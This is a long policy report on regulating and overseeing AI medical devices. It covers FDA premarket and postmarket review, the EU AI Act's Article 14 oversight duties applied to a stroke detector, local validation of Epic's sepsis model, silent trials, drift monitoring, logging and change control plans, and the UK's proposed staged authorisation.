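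The same clinicians could have reviewed 3,000 recommendations from a shadow deployment before sale. They would have had the same chance of finding the problem on real cases, and no wrong recommendation would have affected anyone's care. For this kind of error, moving the review to after the sale gives the regulator no more information and exposes patients to the error in the meantime. Reviewing after the sale is easier to defend if the device prevents a great deal of harm from its first day, because delaying the sale would then harm patients too. But the FDA would need some evidence of that benefit before sale.

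Shadow deployment can't show how clinicians behave once they see the outputs, or how their behaviour changes after a year of mostly good advice. A short trial may not show this either. Monitoring could strengthen human control by measuring whether clinicians still catch errors in practice. Crowell & Moring list three methods that the FDA is considering: repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watching for declining performance. All three examine the device. To assess the clinician using it, reviewers would also have to see what she decided and judge whether she was right.

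The exchange also works only if someone can act on bad results. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for some of its monitoring ideas. She adds that the agency has previously offered to accept data collected after sale in place of earlier evidence, but has been reluctant to do so in practice. That reluctance protects patients as long as the FDA can't quickly restrict a device that fails. By the time monitoring reveals a problem, hospitals may have reorganised their staff around the product, and removing it could leave patients with nobody to do the work.

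A sound exchange would therefore be narrower than the one Innolitics wants. Before sale, makers would still have to show how often the device makes dangerous errors, that it defers and stops when it should, and that a realistic group of users can catch planted mistakes. The FDA could then leave for later what can only be learned from long use, such as whether users catch fewer mistakes as they come to trust the device. It could also set in advance how low the catch rate can fall before the maker must restrict or withdraw the device.

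## The European duty to build in human oversight

The FDA can ask a maker how clinicians will catch its device's mistakes, but much of its advice on the subject is not binding. The European Union's AI Act, a general law that came into force in August 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This duty applies to medical devices only from 2 August 2028. A separate reform, on which EU health ministers agreed a position in December 2026, could stop the duty from ever applying to them directly.

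### Which devices are high-risk

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under a listed EU law such as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and if that law requires an independent conformity assessment. According to slides from the German industry association BVMed (2026), makers can declare conformity without a notified body only for devices in Class I, the lowest risk class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa or higher, so most AI devices are high-risk.

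A maker can't avoid these duties by showing clinicians the basis for its software's advice, as it sometimes can in the United States. The antibiotic adviser that needs no FDA authorisation would probably count as high-risk in Europe, because doctors use it to choose a treatment.

### Article 14 applied to a stroke detector

Suppose a company sells software that looks for blocked arteries on brain CT scans and alerts the on-call stroke doctor on her phone when it finds one. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording, as amended to July 2026, that the company will have to follow.

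Paragraph 1 covers the whole design, including the screens. If the phone shows only a red banner and a thumbnail of the scan, the doctor can't judge whether the alert is right. She needs to be able to quickly open the full scan on a display good enough for diagnosis.

Under paragraph 2, oversight has to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of normal use. With this product, the obvious misuse is to treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear and leave the scan until morning. The company can't dismiss this as the hospital's mistake, because it is easy to predict.

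Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The company can build a measure into the software where this is technically feasible, specify one for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For example, if it wants doctors to look at the scan before they see where the software has marked a blockage, it could program the software to hide the mark until the doctor enters her own reading, or put an instruction in the manual. Both are oversight measures under the Act, but a tired doctor can skip the instruction. Stroke patients lose brain tissue when treatment is delayed, so a sensible version of the built-in measure would send the alert at once and hide only the mark.

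Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". For each, the table gives a requirement for the stroke detector and a way to test it.

| Ability in Article 14 | Requirement for the stroke detector | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice malfunctions | The screen states that the software does not look for bleeding or for blockages in small arteries, and warns of blurred scans | Doctors pick out the scans that the software can't assess |
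| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | A scan without an alert carries the label "not yet read" instead of "normal" | Doctors read scans on which the software has missed a blockage |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A score of 80 comes with the share of such patients who really had a blockage | Doctors explain the score and choose the next step |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | One tap rejects an alert and informs everyone who received it | The stroke team stands down within a set time |
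| (e) Intervene or stop the system safely | A named person can switch the software off at any hour, and every screen then shows that it is off | Staff handle a simulated failure at night |

The last row matters even for a stroke detector, which can't overdose anyone. If the detector stops without a notification, staff may take the lack of alerts to mean that no patient has a blockage. Reversal also has limits, because a doctor who cancels an alert after it has sent a patient towards another hospital can't recover the time the ambulance has spent on the road.

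### Instructions, logs and trained staff

Much of what Article 14 depends on is in other articles of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out their text with the recent changes marked.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to give the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and the oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups. If the stroke company knows that its software misses more blockages in patients with metal clips in their arteries, for instance, it would have to disclose this.

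Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. A useful log for the stroke detector would include the time of each scan, the software version, the score and the time of any alert. The Act does not explicitly require a medical device's log to include the clinician's response. Without that response, a log can help an investigator reconstruct a software crash, but not find out whether doctors have stopped opening the scans. It would be sensible for the company to record the response too, since a hospital will need it to monitor the software after release.

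Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital, to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Van de Sande and colleagues list four conditions for oversight: knowledge, authority, the ability to intervene and time. These articles cover the first three but not time. A hospital could argue that it has complied by training its stroke doctor, even if she also covers the emergency department and has 20 seconds for each alert. A strict reading of "support" would include a workable schedule, but the Act doesn't explicitly require one.

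### What a notified body would check

Makers of AI devices will not need a second certificate for the AI Act. Under Article 43, the notified body that assesses the device under the MDR also checks the AI Act's requirements, provided that it has shown it has the expertise. The maker can put everything in one technical file. For the stroke detector, the part of the assessment that concerns oversight might go like this:

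1. The assessor reads the intended purpose and finds out who is supposed to oversee the software, and when.
2. She goes through the risk analysis and marks every risk that the company expects a doctor to reduce.
3. For each one, she checks whether the company has built in a measure or left it to the hospital. If it has left it to the hospital, she asks why.
4. She compares the instructions with the test results, to see whether the company has disclosed the weaknesses it found.
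5. She looks at how the company tested the measures, and on whom.
6. She confirms that the log records enough to reconstruct a missed stroke.

Much of this is familiar from device law. Slides published by BVMed on the official guidance about the AI Act and the MDR list the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, alongside the MDR's general safety requirements. One of the MDR requirements is that makers consider users' knowledge, training and working environment when they reduce the risk of use errors. A maker could read this to include automation bias, or could test only whether doctors can operate the software. Article 14 names automation bias, so the maker can't leave it out of the technical file.

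Assessors do not inspect each hospital that later buys the product. If the software's safety depends on a doctor opening every scan within ten minutes, they can at least insist that the company test whether ordinary hospitals manage this.

Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning after certification needs no new assessment for changes that the maker planned and documented at the first one. For example, the maker might plan to make the stroke detector less sensitive if hospitals complain about false alarms. The detector would then miss more blockages, and doctors who had learned to rely on the earlier version would have to find them. The original assessment should therefore cover how the maker will tell doctors about such changes and whether it will repeat the test with users.

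### Awareness of bias without a measure of it

Critics of Article 14 object that clause (b) requires makers to help people stay aware of automation bias but sets no standard for how much bias is acceptable. On the practical side, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with experiments on whether oversight works, which take far more resources and depend on the setting.

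Making doctors aware of automation bias does not ensure that they catch more errors. In the 2025 ChatGPT trial, planted errors misled even physicians who had trained to evaluate AI output. Suppose the stroke company adds a half-hour course on automation bias. The share of doctors who can explain the term rises from 50% to 95%, but the share of the software's missed blockages that doctors catch rises only from 45% to 48%. On a checklist, the company has satisfied clause (b), although patients are hardly any safer.

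The wording is also one-sided because it covers only excessive reliance. A doctor who dismissed every alert would show no automation bias, but her patients would get no benefit from the software. Clause (c), on interpreting the output correctly, offers some protection against this, though it doesn't specify a measure either.

The vague wording is defensible because Article 14 also covers software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, and no single catch rate would make sense for all of these. Paragraph 1 also requires oversight to be effective, which gives a notified body grounds to ask for results. But legislators were more specific about remote biometric identification, for which paragraph 5 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can check that two people are assigned to this, though the rule doesn't guarantee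 that they look carefully.

A workable standard for devices could have the same doctors read scans on which the software misses a blockage, once without the software and once with it, several weeks apart. The product would pass if their catch rate was at most 10 percentage points lower with the software. This avoids setting the same minimum catch rate for diseases that are easy to detect and those that are difficult.

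Such a test needs more data than companies may expect. Suppose doctors find 70% of these blockages in both conditions, so the software does no harm to their vigilance. With 200 readings in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points. Only an observed drop of less than 1 point would then rule out a true drop of 10, and this harmless product would fail about four times in ten. With 800 readings in each condition, the margin shrinks to about 4.5 points and the product would nearly always pass. (These figures treat the readings as independent, which is optimistic when each doctor reads many scans.)

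Twenty doctors could supply 800 readings if each read the same 40 scans in which the software had missed a blockage. If one scan in ten shows a blockage and the software misses a tenth of those, the company would have to search about 4,000 archived scans to find 40. That is a lot of work for a small company, but it would answer the question that clause (b) leaves open.

Such a test would fit best in a harmonised standard, a technical document that makers can follow to gain a legal presumption that they comply. Those standards are late. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline*, but until Europe agrees on standards, each notified body will have to decide what evidence is enough. One may accept a training leaflet while another requires an experiment, and companies have a reason to prefer the body that asks for less.

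### The postponement to August 2028

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, which had been due to start on 2 August 2027. For most AI medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. The regulation gives as reasons the delay in writing standards and the late arrival of national authorities and assessment procedures. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

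The amendment left AI devices in the high-risk category, but it changed three things that affect oversight:

- The Commission can limit a duty in the AI Act where a product law already gives equal protection. This must not lower the level of protection, so the Commission would find it hard to switch off the clause on automation bias unless device law gained something equivalent.
- A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless, as Taylor Wessing notes, its failure would endanger health or safety. The stroke detector is a product in its own right, so this makes no difference to it. A feature that helps staff to position patients in a scanner might escape.
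- Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They have to take measures to support such knowledge. The hospital's separate duty to assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems remains.

### The revision of the device rules

A separate reform, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, could have a much larger effect. It would simplify the MDR and the related regulation on laboratory tests, and move both laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, 2026) explains that the chapter of the AI Act containing Article 14 would then no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission would instead have to write AI requirements into device law, taking that chapter into account. It would do this through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that it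 adopts under an existing law.

"Taking into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom, so Article 14 could return in device law word for word or in a weaker form. The implementing acts do not exist yet, so nobody can compare them with Article 14.

The European Parliament had already voted for the same move on 26 March 2026, through the Digital Omnibus, according to Medical Device Network. But the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on keeping both sets of duties and got its way, MedTech Europe reports. The Council has been more receptive in the talks on the device rules. In June, the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) recorded that several delegations supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices. Some also wanted to add to the Commission's powers to set AI requirements for the sector.

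On 8 December 2026, EU health ministers approved the Council's negotiating position, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). The same day, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the position would mean fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. This suggests that the ministers kept at least part of the Commission's plan for AI. Parliament's public health committee has also approved a version that largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. As of June, Parliament aimed to adopt its position in early 2027. It must then agree on a final text with the Council.

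Until they agree, the law as amended by the Digital Omnibus stands, and Article 14 will apply to AI devices from August 2028. If the reform takes effect before then and keeps the move to Section B, Article 14 will never have applied to these devices directly.

The proposal could also weaken oversight in a less visible way. According to BVMed's slides, it would rewrite the rule that sorts software into risk classes. Any product that dropped to Class I would no longer need a notified body. Under the present AI Act, it would also stop being high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to it even if devices stayed in Section A. A stroke detector would probably stay in a higher class because its mistakes can leave patients permanently disabled, but makers of lower-risk advice software have more to gain from the change.

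### One set of rules or two

Device companies argue that two laws make them do the same work twice. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove under the MDR that the software is clinically valid, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. MedTech Europe argues that a separate assessment of the AI would repeat that process without adding a useful check for patients. It makes the same argument about glucose monitors that use AI, since the risk to the patient can't be separated from the device. Duplication would hurt small companies most, and the European Commission estimates that small and medium-sized firms make up about 90% of the industry.

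This is a good argument against duplicate paperwork but a weaker one against Article 14, partly because the AI Act already allows one technical file and one assessment. Companies still have to reconcile two sets of definitions and two sets of rules on product changes, and notified bodies need extra expertise, which could create queues. But the pathology software could be clinically valid while pathologists gradually stopped noticing its mistakes, so a requirement to address that risk adds something to device law.

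Testing organisations argue that removing a sector from the AI Act would amount to deregulation. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) examined 12 EU product laws and found AI-specific requirements in one, the machinery law, which covered only some aspects. Without the Act, a notified body would therefore have no specific text on automation bias to rely on. Device law may still address AI's risks, since a general duty to make products safe applies to software of every kind.

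TÜV companies earn money from assessments, so they have an interest in keeping requirements strict. Health Action International, a non-profit organisation without that interest, reaches a similar conclusion. Its *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written about Parliament's earlier attempt, warned that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. It also argued that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap. That seems too strong, because a complete copy that took effect on the same day as the exemption would bind makers just as firmly. The danger is that the copy is incomplete or takes effect after the exemption.

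The German industry association ZVEI supports the move to Section B, but writes in E-HEALTH-COM (2026) that device law must then contain every AI Act requirement that applies to medical devices. It expects this to require few changes. Legislators could keep Article 14 in force for devices until an equivalent rule applies.

They would also have to decide where to put the hospital's duties. Article 26 is in the same chapter as Article 14, so it too would stop applying directly to AI devices. The MDR mainly regulates manufacturers and the companies that import or distribute their products. If Article 14 were copied faithfully into the MDR, the stroke company would still have to make oversight possible, but the hospital might no longer have an EU duty to assign it to someone with the training and authority to do it.

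## Local validation, staged release and monitoring after approval

A hospital that buys an AI device still has to find out whether it works on its own patients, whatever the law requires. Local validation means testing a product on the patients and in the workflow of the site that will use it. The FDA or a notified body sees results from the places where the maker tested the product. Another hospital may have older or sicker patients, a slower laboratory, or doctors who order different tests. A radiologist there can't know how far to trust the software if nobody has measured its accuracy in her department.

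### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis score from Epic Systems, which supplies health record software to many American hospitals, is the best-known case of a model that did worse on local patients. Epic released the score in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it to raise alerts. The software recalculated it for each patient every 15 minutes. The model had no FDA authorisation, and the only evidence for it was Epic's own tests at a few sites, but many authorised devices have little more evidence than that.

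Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 (0.5 is chance) for its sepsis prediction model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital and measured an AUROC of 0.63, which they reported in 2021 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

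| Hospital stays | Number |
|---|---|
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With an alert | 6,971 |
| With sepsis and an alert | 843 |
| With sepsis and no alert | 1,709 |
| With an alert for sepsis that clinicians had not treated promptly | 183 |

About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Only about one in 38 was for a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

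Much of the gap arose because the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic's developers used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way partly learns to predict what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used clinical criteria as well as codes and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients or health systems.

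Other hospitals then tested the model and got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled result of 0.65.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had switched to the new version.

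| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases too early for a reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but the threshold row shows why a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had many more alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14. Tuning probably explains some of the difference, since it left the four sites running slightly different models.

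The last row depends more on the hospital than on the software. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and some hospitals get blood counts faster than others. At Michigan, three in ten patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, so staff had to recognise these cases without a reliable score.

Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saves lives. Epic told them that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

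### From old scans to full use

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends six stages for a new model, from tests on old records to monitoring after release. A hospital that buys a finished product can take a shorter path, such as the one in the table for the head-scan program. The third column, which lists who can order a stop, is a suggestion because hospitals mostly decide this for themselves.

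| Step | What happens | Who can stop it | What the product must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The program reads last year's scans | The purchasing committee | Access to the output for every scan |
| Silent trial | It reads today's scans, but nobody giving care sees the outputs | The doctor who runs the trial | Hidden outputs, stored with the time and software version |
| Limited release | Six radiologists use it on day shifts | Each of them for her own work, and the head of radiology for all | An adjustable threshold and a way to turn it off for one group |
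| Full use | The whole department uses it | A named senior doctor on duty at any hour | Version records and an off switch |
| Withdrawal | The department goes back to its old procedure | The safety committee decides whether the program returns | Continued access to past outputs and a clear sign that the program is off |

The fourth column matters because these people have no real power if only the vendor can change the threshold or turn the program off. The head of radiology, for example, would have to phone a help desk and wait.

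A retrospective test is cheap and may take only a few weeks, but old records are tidier than live ones. A blood test that the laboratory finished at 9:30 may be recorded at 8:00, when the nurse took the sample. A sepsis model tested on that record gets the result an hour and a half earlier than it would on the ward.

A silent trial exposes such problems. It measures how often data are missing, how quickly outputs arrive and how many alerts staff would receive, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*. In the first half of 2024, Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long children will stay in its heart services. The hospital stored the model's predictions for 1,052 admissions, hidden from clinicians, and compared them with the children's actual stays, according to *Clinically-applicable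 prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that there is no formal guidance on how to run or report these trials. An ethics board may need to be involved too, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that in the United States the board must also assess whether the software is a medical device.

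If the hidden output marks a bleed that the radiologist has missed and nobody looks at it for a month, the patient goes untreated even though the hospital had a warning. A radiologist who isn't treating these patients could check each day's disagreements and phone the ward when the program is right. This would slightly spoil the data by changing care for a few patients, but that seems acceptable.

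*High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial can't show how the outputs would change decisions or workload. The limited release is therefore the hospital's first chance to measure how often its overseers catch the program's errors and how often they wrongly override it. On a sample of scans, the six radiologists could give their own readings before they see the program's. The hospital can also adjust the threshold. If the radiologists have started to close the marks without reading them, a threshold that produces fewer marks may help, but the program will miss more bleeds.

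Before full use, the hospital should write down what would make it stop using the software, such as a set number of missed bleeds in a month. People find this harder to agree on once the department depends on it.

Hospitals sometimes have to withdraw a model quickly. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its Epic sepsis alerts because the first wave of COVID-19 patients was triggering false alerts (Finlayson and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2021). Few such cases are on record, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

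### What 60 bleeds can show

Suppose that 60 patients have bleeds during the silent trial and the program finds all of them. This sounds like proof that it hardly ever misses one, but if its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in 60 bleeds is

(1 − p)^60

A program that misses 1% of bleeds has about a 55% chance of a perfect result. That chance falls to 5% only when the miss rate reaches 4.9%. The perfect result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a program that misses about one bleed in 20.

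Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same upper limit, here 3/60 or 5%. This works because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, and e^(−np) equals 0.05 when np is about 3. The program would have to find 300 bleeds in a row to lower the limit to 1%. If it misses one of the 60, the limit rises to nearly 8%.

In this rule, n is the number of bleeds, not the number of scans. If 5% of scans show a bleed, a vendor who advertises "no misses in 1,200 scans" has tested the program on about 60 bleeds. A hospital that takes 40 head scans a day would collect that many in a month, but one that takes four a day would need ten months. Collecting 300 would take the busier hospital five months and the other more than four years.

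The hospital also has to know which scans really showed bleeding. If it relies on the radiologists' reports, any bleed that both the radiologist and the program miss will count as a correct negative. Following up the patients, or having a second radiologist read a sample of the scans, would reveal some of these missed bleeds.

### Drift

Even a careful silent trial measures performance only during the months it runs. Performance may change after release because patients, practice or data have changed, which is called drift. For example, a department may replace its scanner or receive older patients after a nearby hospital closes. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, which covers software for Alzheimer's disease, recommends monitoring for failures, new model versions, changes in scanners and patients, and weaker results in particular subgroups.

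Some of these changes show up within hours. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, a normal result goes from 1 to 88. In a sepsis model still set to the old unit, nearly every patient's result will indicate kidney failure, and the number of alerts will jump. Staff can notice this from the inputs and the number of alerts, without knowing which patients had sepsis.

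A gradual loss of accuracy takes much longer to detect, because the hospital needs the true diagnoses. Suppose the head-scan program normally misses 5% of bleeds, and a new scanner doubles this to 10%. In a hospital with 60 bleeds a month, expected misses rise from three to six a month. If the hospital investigates whenever it counts seven or more misses in a month, it will get a false alarm in about 3% of ordinary months. It will detect the doubled rate in only 39% of months, so detection will take about two and a half months on average. A hospital with six bleeds a month could hardly detect the change within a year.

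### When treatment changes the measured accuracy

Monitoring is even harder if clinicians act on the output, because their treatment can change the outcome that the model predicted. In an invented example, a model flags patients who are likely to deteriorate. During the silent trial, 40 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate. After release, nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of these cases, so only 20 of every 100 flagged patients deteriorate.

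| | Silent trial | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate, as a share of all flagged | 40% | 20% |
| Deteriorations that the model flagged | 80% | 67% |

The model hasn't changed, but it now looks worse by both measures because the alerts work. An analyst might blame drift and retrain it on the new data. The retrained model would learn to rate these patients as lower risk, and it might stop flagging people who stay well only because the alerts bring them help.

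Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the four-site study of the Epic model, patients counted as having sepsis if they had failing organs and a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are for real sepsis. Because of the alerts, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for ten other flagged patients, whose organs are failing for a different reason. All ten now meet the definition, so the share of correct alerts appears to rise from 20% to 30%.

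Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts from the new version may have inflated their results. They found no significant rise in sepsis rates after hospitals switched to it, which is reassuring. But the hospitals had already been getting alerts from the old version, so the earlier rates may have been inflated too.

The cleanest remedy is to keep the software silent for a random share of patients and measure its accuracy on them. *TRIAGE* notes that running software silently makes it possible to detect drift without influencing care. But few hospitals will want to withhold alerts that may save lives, as those from TREWS may. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the Epic model silently but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts. The sites did keep the old version running silently after the new one replaced it. The best time for a hospital to measure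 accuracy cleanly is before the first alert goes live.

### What a log has to record

When something goes wrong, the hospital needs to know whether to fix the software, the way people use it or something else. In every row of this table, a patient's bleed goes untreated for six hours, but the remedy is different.

| What the log shows | What went wrong | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| The scan never reached the program | The connection | The computer network |
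| The program found nothing, and the radiologist agreed | An AI error that the overseer did not catch | The model, and perhaps the display |
| The program marked the bleed, and the radiologist rejected the mark | A wrong override | Training, or a threshold that produces too many false marks |
| The program marked the bleed, and nobody opened the scan | A delay in review | Staffing, or the way alerts reach people |
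| The score was 48, and someone had raised the threshold from 40 to 50 | The hospital's own setting | The threshold and the rule for changing it |

Telling these apart requires a log of the input, the software version, the threshold, the output as displayed, the time someone opened it, and the final decision. The radiologist's own first reading is the most useful addition. Without it, the second row can't show whether she overlooked the bleed or saw it and then dismissed it because of the program's output. For a tool that drafts text, the log should keep both the draft and the version the clinician signed.

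A log doesn't record the true diagnosis, so someone has to add it later, for cases in which everyone agreed as well as for disputed ones.

Clinicians may object to a log of every mistake they make, particularly if their managers can read it. If radiologists expect the log to be used against them, they may start to agree with the program simply because agreement is easier to defend. The hospital could allow only safety reviewers to read the log.

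### Updates approved in advance

Makers often want to improve their software after sale. Reviewing every update from scratch would delay useful ones, but without any review, hospitals could end up with a product that nobody had assessed. A predetermined change control plan is a compromise in which the regulator approves the plan in advance and the maker can then make the changes it covers without a new application. The plan sets out the changes the maker intends to make, how it will carry them out and control them, and how it will assess their effects, according to the *Summary minutes* (2026) of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the UK regulator. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve such plans, and UpDoc's authorisation includes one.

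The maker of the head-scan program might plan to retrain it whenever a new type of scanner comes into use. The plan could allow the release of a new version only if it finds at least 90% of 500 test bleeds the developers have never seen, correctly clears at least 88% of healthy scans, and does no more than 3 points worse for any age group. Adding tumour detection would change the intended use and would need a new application.

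An update can pass all of these tests and still make the overseer's job harder. Suppose the old version missed 10% of bleeds, mostly small ones next to the skull, and the radiologists learned to check there. The new version misses only 8%, but the bleeds it misses are mostly deep in the brain. If nobody tells the radiologists, they will keep checking next to the skull and may catch fewer errors than before. The plan should require the maker to report which kinds of error have changed. The hospital should also be able to postpone an update, run it silently for a few weeks and go back to the old version. The threshold may need to change with the update too, as the two versions of Transpara in the Norwegian comparison suggest.

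All this assumes that the maker decides when the model changes, but a company that builds its product on another firm's language model may not have that control. The company can contract for a fixed version, but the supplier will eventually retire it. The company could write a plan that allows any replacement model that passes certain tests. The regulator would then be approving a model that doesn't exist yet, using tests that the company designed around the current model's weaknesses. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a confidential file from the model's developer, but hospitals would not see it.

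Hospitals can protect themselves a little by giving the product the same 200 old cases each week and comparing its answers with the previous week's. This would reveal many unannounced changes within days, as long as the hospital has first measured how much the answers vary when the product has not changed. It is also one of the few checks available for general-purpose models that no regulator has reviewed, since these have no change plan.

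### The UK's proposed learner stage

In the United Kingdom, regulators may make staged release part of authorisation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which published its recommendations on 10 September. The MHRA's press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares the central idea to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits. If it proved safe and effective there, the MHRA would give it fuller authorisation.

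The learner stage could take place at health care providers that have shown they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, more regular performance reports, a process for makers to report declining accuracy, and fines for those that break the law. Contracts between makers and hospitals would set out who controls which risks, so that front-line staff are not left with all the responsibility after the product arrives.

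Staged authorisation addresses a weakness of a single approval by letting the regulator see how clinicians behave before it allows wide use. But a provider that qualifies as ready for AI will probably have specialists, good records and staff to investigate errors. Its results may be a poor guide to what happens in an understaffed hospital that buys the product afterwards, where overseers have less time and help. BMJ Group's *Regulating AI in healthcare* makes a similar point about small trials, whose fixed staffing does not match that of a busy hospital. The MHRA could require the learner stage to include at least one ordinary hospital, with extra support while the trial lasts.

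The UK Government's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but the new system is not yet in place. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government has committed to "exploring" staged authorisation and will publish a full timetable by spring 2027. The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026. The next phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing devices under supervision, will focus on monitoring after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

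Some of the doubts concern money and staff, and others concern blame. Jennifer Dixon, a member of the Commission and chief executive of the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI on this scale. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, welcomed the Commission's warning about clinicians becoming a "liability sink" but regretted that the Commission made no specific recommendations on product liability law.

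The National Commission wants the MHRA to advise makers on how to account for human factors when they design and test their devices, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) by HSSIB, England's health safety investigator. If the MHRA used that guidance to ask makers for catch rates, meaning how often overseers catch a device's errors, the guidance would fill a gap in American and European rules.

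### Certificates for products and for hospitals

Until the rules change, hospitals can also look for voluntary certificates. BS 30440, which the British Standards Institution published in 2023, specifies the evidence that a supplier should have for its product at each phase: inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring. An auditor can check the supplier against the standard, so each hospital doesn't have to write its own questionnaire. The audit can establish that the supplier has tested the product properly and has a plan for monitoring it, but it can't establish what threshold the hospital should use.

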